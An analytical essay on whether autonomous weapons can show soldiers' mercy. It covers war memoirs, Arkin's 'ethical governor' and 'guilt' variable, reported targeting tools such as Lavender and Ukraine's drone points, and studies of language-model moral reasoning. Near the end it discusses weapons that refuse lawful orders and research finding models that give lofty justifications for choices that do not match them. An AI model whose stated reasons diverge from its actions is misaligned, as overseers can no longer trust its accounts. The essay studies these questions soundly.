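In April 1865, as the Confederates gave up Petersburg and Richmond, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw a mass of their soldiers escaping across a bridge. He could have brought up artillery, but he later wrote that he "had not the heart" to turn it on defeated and fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. In his memoirs he also gives a tactical reason: he wanted to set off in pursuit immediately. Soldiers who run away without surrendering are still lawful targets. Zając notes that the men Grant spared fought his troops again over the following week, in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant also worried that they would get away and become guerrillas. That didn't happen, but preventing it took great effort, some luck and decisions made by other people.

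In 2004 Paul Scharre, then a US Army Ranger, was watching a road in Afghanistan with a small team when a farmer noticed them. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the soldiers, glancing at them often. She was spotting for Taliban fighters. The team heard a chirping sound and thought she was whistling to her goats, but later realised that she had been carrying a radio. Villagers began to gather below, so the team called for extraction and ended the day's mission.

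The law of war sets no minimum age for combatants, and Scharre concludes that the girl was a lawful target because she was taking part in hostilities. But the team never considered shooting her, and he later said in a lecture that doing so would have been wrong (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*). It is hard to know how sparing her affected the mission, because the farmer had seen the team before she arrived and the mission might have failed anyway.

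Scharre told Freethink that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl". This slightly overstates the case, since the robot would have killed her only if it had also been told to attack whenever the law allowed. But if the people who wrote its instructions hadn't thought about children, it might well have killed her.

### What others have made of the stories

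Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow a soldier to kill an enemy who is bathing or smoking, but he still thinks the five refusals go "to the heart of the war convention". In his view, saying that someone has a right to life means recognising him as a fellow creature, as valuable as oneself. He thinks an enemy breaks that relationship while he is trying to kill you, and that an ordinary act like lighting a cigarette restores it.

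Walzer's explanation fits Lussu and Orwell well, but not Graves, who didn't mind the sergeant shooting the bather. Owen's men may have been laughing too much to shoot. So even in Walzer's collection, only some of the soldiers seem to have held fire for the reason he describes.

Leveringhaus bases his argument on soldiers' ability not to shoot, which autonomous weapons lack. A soldier can refuse an order, and history suggests that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders. People may be unable to predict whom an autonomous weapon will select, but once it has selected someone, it will attack. In an earlier article, which Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he wrote that such a weapon can't take pity on "the poor sod" it was programmed to target and put its gun down.

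Leveringhaus agrees that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, but he thinks that rights are not all that matters morally, and that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. Bomber crews fly so high that they have little chance to change their minds, but he says that someone on board still has to press the button, whereas nobody has to once an autonomous weapon is on its way. He accepts that a weapon is nearly as objectionable as an autonomous one if a human supervisor could override it in theory but hardly ever in practice. He also grants that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency.

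Zając also argues that, because of this inability, a machine would never refuse to fight because it thought the war was unjust. Governments would therefore lose one of the current obstacles to waging unjust wars. He considers this a valid concern, but it is about the wider effects of obedience and would apply even if every individual target were treated properly.

Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, worried more directly about the people who would die. In a passage quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, he argued that people sometimes hold back even when force is lawful, and that lives will be lost if weapons remove this restraint. He described such moments with the phrase "it's lawful, but it's awful". But an army could set its weapons to use less force than the law allows.

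Cantrell (2019), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes a weapon that would avoid or capture enemies by default and kill only when a rule obliged it to, for instance to stop the enemy from capturing a member of its squad. Another rule would forbid lethal force against any enemy soldier who poses no direct threat to the weapon or to soldiers nearby. Cantrell admits that this would be hard to program, but if it worked, the weapon would probably spare the bather, the smoker and Orwell's runner. It would be more merciful than Graves's sergeant. This is a good answer to Heyns but not to Leveringhaus, because the weapon still couldn't depart from its instructions.

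### A weapon that holds fire at random

Whether that matters depends on why the ability to do otherwise is valuable. It might be valuable in itself, or only as a sign that someone is responding to reasons. The weapon imagined earlier, which spares 5 per cent of lawful targets at random, helps distinguish these possibilities because it can do otherwise without responding to reasons.

In an invented example, an army encounters 100 lawful targets, 10 of them in a position like the bather's. Human soldiers spare 4 of those 10 and 1 of the other 90. The random weapon also spares 5 in total. A third weapon follows a rule against attacking anyone who is undressed and unarmed.

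| | Spared out of 10 like the bather | Spared out of the other 90 | Total spared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Random weapon | 0.5 on average | 4.5 on average | 5 on average |
| Weapon with the rule | 10 | 0 | 10 |

I think few people would accept that the random weapon is as good as the soldiers, but it would be if all that mattered was that things could have gone differently. The girl with the goats makes this even harder to accept. The random weapon would kill her 19 times out of 20 and otherwise spare her only by chance, just as it might spare a man setting up a mortar.

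Leveringhaus could reply that nobody exercises an ability in a random draw, but as before, this leads back to the soldier's reasons.

Scharre's team is an opposite case that suggests the same thing. If shooting the girl was never an option for them, then in a sense they couldn't have done otherwise, and nobody thinks less of them for that. They would probably have acted differently if the scout had been a grown man with a rifle. Their decision depended on who she was, unlike the random weapon's decisions, which don't depend on anything about the target.

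The weapon with the rule responds to something about the target, and it spares more people than the soldiers do. The table can't show whether the weapon treats a man's vulnerability as a reason or merely registers it, which is the problem Rule B raised. The weapon also responds only to what its designers thought of. Nobody would have put a man holding up his trousers on a list of people to spare before Orwell wrote about one. A soldier's freedom to depart from his instructions is therefore useful, even if it has no value in itself, because it lets him act on reasons that nobody anticipated.

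### What memoirs leave out

The stories show that some soldiers hold fire and explain it by pointing to something about the enemy, but not how often this happens. Orwell says his story demonstrates "nothing very much", because such things happen all the time in all wars, but he had no way to count them.

People also write down what they find memorable, and a man who shot a bather may be less willing to tell the story than a man who spared one. We know about Graves's sergeant only because Graves wrote about him. Owen, Graves and Orwell were also exceptional writers, and the men beside them may not have felt as they did. Several of the accounts appeared long after the events (Grant's after about twenty years), and by then a soldier may sincerely remember a better reason than the one he had.

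In the same essay, Orwell insists that atrocities really happen, and that horror stories are more likely to be true because the same ones recur in war after war. Writers who quote his account of the soldier holding up his trousers rarely mention this.

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that on average no more than 15 per cent of American infantrymen had fired their weapons during an engagement in the Second World War, and about 25 per cent in the best companies. He said the figures came from interviews with about 400 companies soon after they had fought, and he thought a deep and usually unconscious resistance to killing explained much of the failure to fire.

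Other historians have found little to support the figures. Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks show no sign of the calculations needed to produce them, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall couldn't remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Even if the figures were right, they wouldn't measure mercy, because a soldier might not fire out of terror or because he can't see anyone to fire at.

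Heller uses a later figure to argue the opposite, that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when they are legally entitled to. The statistic he cites, from Vietnam, is for soldiers who *shoot at* the enemy, not soldiers who kill. It is also a percentage of soldiers rather than of opportunities to shoot, so it doesn't show how often soldiers hold fire. Suppose 30 soldiers have 10 chances each to shoot, and 27 of them, or 90 per cent, fire at least once. If those 27 fire every time, soldiers hold fire on 10 per cent of the 300 occasions. If each of them fires only once, soldiers hold fire on 91 per cent.

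In the earlier example of 200 lawful targets, the result depended heavily on whether soldiers spare 1 in 20 or 1 in 100, and neither the memoirs nor the firing figures can establish the rate.

### Counting the failures of compassion

Heller thinks that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion must also count the times it fails. He cites a project that listed 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being killed intentionally. He adds that compassion can't prevent mistakes, citing an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion also has little chance to operate in much of modern war, because a soldier who fires a rocket at a target 50 miles away never sees whom it hits.

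This is a serious objection to the claim that soldiers' compassion makes war safer for civilians. But many massacres are a matter of policy, and a government that orders soldiers to commit one could give machines the same order, which some of the soldiers might refuse. Heller answers that engineers could build in a ban on attacking civilians that no commander could override, but a government that wanted a massacre would be unlikely to ask for that feature.

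Soldiers' failures of compassion also count differently when the target is lawful. A soldier who feels no compassion for an enemy taking a bath kills him lawfully, and a weapon that attacks every lawful target would kill him too. In such cases, soldiers' failures are no reason to prefer that weapon, since it would never spare anyone, but they might be a reason to prefer Cantrell's.

Heller doubts that sparing such men is good, because the German at Anzio might have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. He adds that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country. The first argument would also justify killing prisoners, since they might escape and commit crimes, but nobody may kill them for that. The second is right about how common mercy can be, but it doesn't show that any particular act of mercy is wrong. Leveringhaus himself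 says it may be inappropriate to show mercy to a militia that is about to commit a massacre.

### Who bears the risk

The sergeant at Anzio had a more specific complaint, which Zając develops into a general argument. A soldier who spares an enemy usually passes the risk on to his comrades. Grant could at least estimate that risk and had the legal authority to impose it on his men, but a private can't estimate it and has no such authority. Autonomous weapons would replace low-ranking soldiers like him. Zając therefore expects these soldiers' mercy to do more harm than good on average if their side is in the right, and thinks they shouldn't be fighting at all if it isn't.

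He makes an exception for wars like the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides. Many of the soldiers were conscripts who faced severe punishment for refusing to fight, and sparing one another could grow into an unspoken local truce that saved lives on both sides. Three of Walzer's five stories come from that war.

Zając's estimate may be too pessimistic even for a just war. Suppose two armies of 100,000 soldiers each kill 10,000 of the other's. The average soldier causes a tenth of a death over the whole war, so sparing him leads to about 0.1 more deaths on the other side, or fewer if the war is half over. If only these deaths matter, mercy does more harm than good only when an enemy's life counts for less than a tenth of a comrade's. This calculation leaves out whatever else the spared soldier does to help his side win, and some soldiers are much more dangerous than average.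 Orwell's runner, for example, may have been carrying orders for an attack. It also leaves out that the merciful soldier's comrades never agreed to take the risk.

Zając takes more seriously the cases of child soldiers and of adults forced to fight by threats to kill them or their families. He thinks commanders could largely deal with these cases by changing a weapon's instructions, and notes that height alone would identify many children. He also predicts that autonomous weapons would make untrained conscripts useless in battle, so armies would stop sending them, much as the machine gun ended cavalry charges. The comparison is not very reassuring, because generals kept sending infantry against machine guns for years.

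His argument about comrades is also weaker when machines do the fighting. Zając makes the same point about child soldiers: with no friendly lives at stake, an army can go much further to capture a child instead of killing her. The same applies to the man at the stream if the army that sent the weapon has no soldiers within his reach. He may still hurt someone later, but that evening he can do little more than damage equipment, so letting him finish washing carries much less risk than it would have for a patrol.

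## Existing systems: how software counts factors for and against a strike

In the 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that would have let the man at the stream finish washing unless the weapon's orders required an attack. The US Army Research Office funded the project, which tested Arkin's hypothesis that autonomous weapons could behave more humanely than soldiers. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor", which can block an attack, and an "ethical adaptor", which takes weapons away from the robot after an attack goes wrong. Arkin and his coauthors tested both in simulation, using numbers they had made up.

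### Permission to fire

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons. Arkin named it after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. It applies prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking near cultural property, and obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement, while the prohibitions also come from the law of war.

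The robot must first identify the target with enough certainty. If *F₁, F₂…* are the prohibitions that might apply and *O₁, O₂…* the obligations, it may then fire only if

*not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and the attack is proportionate.*

| | An obligation applies | No obligation applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prohibition applies | holds fire | holds fire |
| No prohibition applies | fires, if proportionate | holds fire |

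Each prohibition is a defeater, so a single one blocks the attack no matter how many obligations favour it or how important the target is. Surrender also blocks the attack, and the robot then tells friendly forces to take the man prisoner.

The bottom right cell is more surprising. A weapon that attacked every lawful target, as Shany and Shereshevsky feared, would fire here. Arkin's governor requires an order as well as permission, so if the rules of engagement mention convoys but not lone soldiers, it does not fire on the man at the stream. Cantrell's later proposal for a weapon that kills only when a rule obliges it to has much the same structure as Arkin's governor.

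Still, nothing in this part of the governor counts the man's life as a reason to spare him. The robot holds fire because it has no instruction to kill him, just as a driver whose directions don't include a left turn goes straight without having any reason to avoid the left. Adding one line to the rules of engagement, such as an order to attack any enemy soldier in the area, would be enough to make the robot attack him.

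One of the simulations shows that the governor can block an attack for reasons unrelated to mercy. A drone with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers finds some of them at a funeral. Arkin and colleagues based the scenario loosely on a real event. The drone's software proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, not because of the funeral. This prohibition wouldn't have protected the soldiers if they had buried their comrade in an open field, and as written, it would also have protected soldiers unloading ammunition among the graves. Someone like Orwell might hold fire because the men were burying a friend, wherever the grave was.

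### The cost of an attack

If the prohibitions and obligations allow an attack, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It searches through the available weapons and ways of using them for a combination that is likely to disable the target with little harm to civilians. It allows more harm when the target is more important, and blocks the attack if every option would cause too much.

In another of the group's simulations, the governor finds a way to attack a convoy without damaging a nearby hospital or block of flats, but the attack might kill the people in a taxi. The governor allows the attack. The possible deaths count against the attack but do not rule it out, much as they would under the law's rules on proportionality and precautions.

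At this point the prototype also counted enemy soldiers. It estimated the "carnage" of an attack from damage to buildings and from casualties among civilians, friendly troops and enemy combatants. This is the closest the design comes to Rule B, which subtracts a weight for the target's own life. But the search covered only attacks that would neutralise the target. Suppose two attacks would each destroy a commander's vehicle without harming civilians, but one would kill 2 soldiers standing near it and the other 6. Counting enemy casualties favours the first attack over the second, but it doesn't favour leaving the commander alone. The limits that could stop an attack altogether seem to have concerned only collateral damage.

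### A variable called guilt

After each attack, the ethical adaptor compares the harm that the robot detects with the harm it predicted. If the actual harm is greater by more than a set margin, a number called guilt goes up by

*a × (β − θ).*

Here *β* is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, and the amounts by which noncombatant casualties and civilian damage each exceeded what the target's importance allowed. The threshold *θ* is fixed for each robot, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. Criticism from operators can also raise the total, which never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. As the total rises, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum it loses all its weapons but can still do reconnaissance.

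In one scenario the robot expects no civilian harm, but its bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Arkin and colleagues set *a* at 0.75 for this mission of middling importance. Suppose each noncombatant death adds 10 to *β*, and each death that the target's importance didn't allow adds another 20. If neither death was allowed, and we ignore the building and set *θ* at 0, *β* is 60 and guilt rises by 45. On a more important mission with *a* at 0.25, the same deaths would raise guilt by only 15. If the robot loses its most powerful weapon when guilt reaches 30, it would lose it only on the first mission.

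The importance of the military goal therefore counts twice, because it affects both how many deaths the robot may cause and how much guilt the excess deaths produce. Guilt also depends, oddly, on a failed prediction. If the robot had predicted two civilian deaths and two civilians had died, its self-assessment would have added no guilt, whereas a soldier who knowingly accepted those deaths might feel guilty for the rest of his life. The mechanism makes more sense as a way to stop a robot whose damage estimates have proved unreliable.

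The variable takes away the robot's options in response to past harm. It is not a defeater or a cost in the decision about a particular target, and killing enemy soldiers doesn't increase it. It could still save an enemy soldier. If the variable had reached its maximum an hour before the robot found the man at the stream, he would live only because other people had died.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that "guilt" is only the name of a variable and that the robot feels nothing. They also admit that the design lacks compassion, partly because there are few usable models of it, but they argue that a robot that obeys the law does exhibit compassion. They list those who would benefit as civilians, the wounded, other noncombatants, civilian property and the environment, but not enemy soldiers who can still fight. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add compassion and empathy to non-military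 robots, particularly those that look after children and elderly people.

An essay from the Dakota Digital Academy defends Arkin's approach by pointing out that a robot has no fear for its own safety, so it can hold fire when in doubt, while a soldier might have to shoot. This helps anyone who might be a civilian, but it helps the man at the stream less, because the weapon above him already has a confidence level of 97 per cent.

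### Profiles and scores

Autonomous weapons already in service seem to work more simply. They compare what their sensors detect with a target profile, a description of what they may attack. A Phalanx gun looks for fast objects coming towards the ship, and the profile of an ordinary anti-personnel mine is little more than enough weight on a pressure plate. A profile can include exceptions, which act as defeaters, but the weapon treats anything else that fits the profile as a target.

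Decision-support systems often produce a score instead. The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli tool. Human Rights Watch (2024) says it uses machine learning to rate how likely each resident of Gaza is to belong to an armed group. Fortune (2024) reports that almost everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100, citing an investigation in +972 magazine based on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of that investigation.

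The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that Lavender or Habsora ("the Gospel"), a similar tool for buildings and other objects, selects targets autonomously. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

| Claim | Basis for it | The IDF's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
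| Lavender scores people, and officers set the score that makes someone a target | Media reports; Israeli officers' descriptions of a similar tool | Inclusion in the database is never enough to make someone a target |
| For a junior militant, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths, and for some commanders more than 100 | Unnamed officers | Staff assess the expected harm separately for each strike |
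| One user spent about 20 seconds checking each target | An unnamed officer | An analyst must examine the evidence, and an authorised officer must approve the target |

Some of the evidence for scoring comes from the Israeli military itself. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with a 2024 statement in which the IDF denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But the presentation doesn't confirm the reported civilian-death allowances or the 20-second checks, which are based on the officers' accounts.

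If the reports are right, Lavender's score has the same function as the 0.97 in Rule A, so raising the threshold would spare people only because they were less likely to be militants. Human Rights Watch also objects that rating a whole population creates a presumption against some people based on their contacts or how often they change phones, whereas the law of war presumes people to be civilians.

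Under the reported allowances, civilian deaths count against a strike but are permitted up to a limit, as in the proportionality test. The limit is higher for targets of higher rank, and nothing in the reports indicates that the target's own life is given any weight.

Another reported tool, "Where's Daddy?", notifies operators when a person already marked as a target enters a particular place, often his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. A soldier might hesitate to kill a man who has just come home to his children, but in the reported use, his return signals that he can now be attacked.

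If the IDF's account is right, these tools only help analysts find information, and any weighing happens later. The IDF says a commander takes "operational, policy, humanitarian, and legal considerations" into account. Humanitarian considerations could include an enemy soldier's life, but the IDF doesn't say whether they do. On this account, even if we knew everything about the software, we couldn't learn from it whether anyone had a reason to spare that soldier.

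The officers' testimony is less reassuring. The one who spent 20 seconds on each target said that a human added nothing except "a stamp of approval", in an interview that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes from The Guardian. Another officer said that everyone there had lost people on October 7, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A cold procedure may keep a grieving officer's desire for revenge out of the decision, but Renic and Schwarz worry about this kind of dispassion.

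### Points for prisoners

Ukraine has a scoring system that favours taking enemy soldiers alive. Under its "e-points" scheme, drone units upload videos of successful attacks, analysts in Kyiv check them, and the units exchange their points for equipment. The scheme rewards people and does not itself select targets.

According to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025), killing an infantryman earned 12 points, killing a drone operator earned 25, and using a drone to capture a soldier earned 120. An analyst quoted in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* said a capture was worth ten times as much as a kill.

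Suppose a drone crew could certainly kill a soldier, or could try to make him surrender with a probability *p* of success, and he would escape if the attempt failed. Going by points alone, the crew should try to capture him if

*120p > 12,* or *p > 0.1.*

So even a fairly poor chance of a capture would be worth taking. A rule like this could save many lives, but according to both the newspaper and the broadcaster, the reason for it is that Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange for its own. If Russia stopped exchanging prisoners, the case for the extra points would largely disappear, although the captured soldiers' lives would matter as much as before. The rule resembles the version of Rule B in which the 1 stands for the price of the missile, and it would award no points for letting the man at the stream finish washing.

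The points don't fully determine what units do. The commander of one leading drone regiment told The Guardian that orders come first, even when the targets are worth few points. The government also changes the point values as its priorities change, and in 2025 it doubled the reward for killing infantry. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, called the process of assigning point values to lives "pretty much emotionless". Later, as Ukraine's defence minister, he said that the more targets units destroy, the more points they earn.

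The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report, describes a submitted video in which a Russian soldier notices a drone when it is almost upon him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. A second video shows him lying motionless. The Post couldn't verify the footage, and he may have raised his hands in surrender or in panic. If he was trying to surrender, he was not spared, even though prisoners earn extra points and a human pilot was watching the video.

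Much less is public about the targeting software used in Ukraine. Fedorov told The Guardian that the scheme also rewards the use of drones whose AI recommends targets and guides the last part of the flight, but his description doesn't make clear what the AI takes into account. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The US military uses it for targeting, among other things, but what it takes into account is also unclear.

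None of these systems, as publicly described, counts a lawful target's life as a reason to spare him. Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from this, since Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and Ukraine now classifies its point values. An army could have software that favours sparing lone or harmless soldiers and keep it secret so that the enemy can't exploit it. Commanders may also order restraint that never appears in the software.

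Secrecy also makes it harder to check the main counterargument, that better targeting saves enough civilians to outweigh such concerns. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with targeting AI in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the technology came in, though the timing alone doesn't show that the AI caused it. The software was also early, so newer systems may do better.

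### Weapons that refuse orders

A weapon with Arkin's governor would disobey an officer who ordered it to bomb a hospital. Arthur Holland Michel calls this agentic refusal in the summary of *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), meaning that a system rejects or departs from an instruction to serve a higher goal. Chatbots already do this when someone asks how to make mustard gas. A weapon might similarly refuse to destroy a target because many civilians are nearby.

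Most people would welcome a weapon that refuses unlawful orders, and even opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes seem to want one. Amnesty International, for example, objects that autonomous weapons can't refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel accepts that refusals could prevent unlawful attacks, but argues that stopping a person from breaking the law doesn't enable him to comply with it, because complying means deliberately doing what the law requires. When a machine blocks the person's order, his intention no longer determines whether the law is followed, so he has neither complied with the law nor violated it, but done "some third thing". Holland Michel thinks the problem gets worse as the refusals follow the law more closely, because they leave less for the human to do.

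This is convincing when the weapon blocks an officer's unlawful order. He deserves no credit for the result and may well deserve blame for the order. It is less convincing about his lawful orders. Suppose he gives 100 orders and the weapon refuses the 3 that are unlawful. If he checked for civilians before each of the other 97, he complied with the law just as he would have with an ordinary weapon. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used examples of this kind to argue that a person can be responsible for a choice even if something would have stopped him from choosing otherwise. Human subordinates can refuse illegal orders too, and people don't usually think that a sergeant's willingness to do so prevents his officer from following the law.

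Holland Michel's concern is stronger if officers stop checking because they expect the weapon to check for them. The 97 attacks might still be lawful, but the officer would have done little to ensure that. An override would give him back the choice. Arkin and colleagues consider one for their guilt mechanism, provided the operator accepts responsibility and a later review. But if the officer could override the weapon's refusals of unlawful orders, he could also carry out the 3 unlawful attacks, and the people those attacks would kill have good reason to prefer a weapon that refuses.

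This kind of refusal is a rule that blocks harm, even if the software has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage to decide whether the rule applies. It applies when an attack would be unlawful, so it does not protect the man at the stream. A weapon could also refuse a lawful order. Under Rule B, it would refuse to attack him at an advantage of 0.5 because of the number standing for his life. That would be much closer to a reason against harm, but an army might regard the refusal as a malfunction.

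Holland Michel's problem would then take a different form. The officer would have complied with the law whether or not the weapon fired. But he wouldn't have shown the man mercy, since he had ordered the attack. The man would finish washing and walk back to his unit, although nobody at the scene had chosen to spare him.

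## Experiments: how language models handle moral considerations

Arkin's governor could block an attack only on grounds an engineer had listed beforehand. Purves and colleagues had such machines in mind when they argued that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. Developers train large language models, the software behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Nobody gives these models a list of moral considerations. But if someone describes the man at the stream and asks what matters, the answer will probably mention that he is alone, poses no immediate threat and will die.

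Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that not long ago people commonly believed that to get machines to reason morally, engineers would have to program a moral theory, infer values from people's choices, or discover some equivalent of the way children learn morality. Ordinary training turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning. Whether these models can bring up a reason against harming someone therefore matters less than whether that reason affects what they do.

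### Good answers and memorised ones

In a Nature paper, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence to explain why good answers aren't enough. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026).

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the terms to Noam Chomsky's linguistics. A person's knowledge of a language explains why she usually speaks it correctly, so her correct speech is good evidence of that knowledge. The same inference is risky with a language model because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. It is hard to tell whether a model is working through a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text, which includes most of the standard moral test questions and much commentary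 on them. A model that recommends sparing a soldier who is holding up his trousers may be repeating Orwell's essay rather than reasoning about the case. This resembles Eggert's moral room, except that the training text is much larger than the room's rulebook and was not written as a set of rules.

Haas and colleagues therefore want tests with unfamiliar cases, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to ask the same question in several forms, because some models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short open reply. Finally, they want tests to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May doesn't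 think current systems are morally competent, but says future ones might be.

Many existing tests can't detect the difference. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions wouldn't be good at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

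### Finding what matters in a scene

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested the moral reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing that some came from machines.

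The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, and every model did at least as well as the human respondents on all five parts. The second used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. The other three did about as well as people. According to the study's statistical model, an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second.

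The drop is modest, and its cause is uncertain because the new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered. The human answers also had an advantage, since the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, which may mean that philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or that the assessors couldn't recognise when it did. Developers have since replaced all six models.

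The experiment still identifies a problem with most moral test cases, including those in debates about weapons. They present facts that someone has already selected as morally relevant. "An enemy soldier is washing alone at a stream", for example, mentions that he is alone but leaves out the colour of the rocks. A weapon's sensors would detect a warm shape beside cold water, along with a parked lorry, some goats and the wind speed, and the software would have to work out from that data what was morally relevant.

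Zhu and Lazar reach a more optimistic conclusion than Kilov and colleagues, whose study Lazar also worked on. They reanalyse *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric listing the points a good analysis should cover, and another model checked whether an answer covered each one. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

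Zhu and Lazar think this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers wrote rubrics while the models wrote essays. A good essay leaves things out; Orwell's explanation of why he didn't shoot, for example, would fail most rubrics. So Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, and measured how much of the content of the philosophers' rubrics appeared in the models' rubrics.

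| Model | Human points covered by its rubric | Score of its essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The models also added considerations that the philosophers had missed. In a set of 100 cases, chosen because the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the rubrics of 11 models and 2,542 found only in the human ones. Much of what the models added was advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, which some people wouldn't count as a moral consideration. The two sides were roughly even on consequences, harm and benefit. Respect for dignity appeared 50 times among the models' extra points and 4 times among the philosophers'.

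LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in the last two rows of the table, are small models that write much weaker essays, yet their rubrics cover more of the human points than Gemini's. Listing considerations seems to be easy for language models, so a long list is weak evidence of what else they can do. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard, and that rewriting these raised the average essay score from 70.9 to 89.3. The higher scores are weak evidence too, because general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, a very small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0.

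The pessimistic and optimistic findings are compatible. Benchmark dilemmas have usually been tidied up, and models may be good at listing the considerations in such cases but sometimes miss them in messier ones. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this, and they don't claim that models reach their judgements for the right reasons. But their results do show that a machine can raise considerations its programmers didn't write down.

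### Reasons on paper

A soldier who talks about the sanctity of life but shoots everyone he is allowed to shoot gives life little weight. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap between moral reasoning and choices in 13 language models. They collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, such as the trolley problem and whether to steal food. Other models then scored the answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through obeying laws and social rules, to following universal principles.

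The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20 per cent for human adults, about half of whom reason at the fourth stage. Model size made little difference, and neither did asking the model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher. In most models, the stage of the reasoning matched the choice fairly well. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave higher-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage better. For example, a model might appeal to the equal dignity of human beings and then pick the option that only follows the rules. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling", and they suspect that training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without reasoning that way.

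The evidence for that suspicion is weaker than the label suggests. A choice doesn't belong to a stage in the way a justification does, since someone can refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he respects other people's rights. A model's use of principled language in all six dilemmas isn't damning either, since a moral philosopher would probably do the same. The scoring models had similar training and may be biased toward that language. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how far the models diverge from people, with a range starting at about 0.20 in one passage and every model above 0.60 in another.

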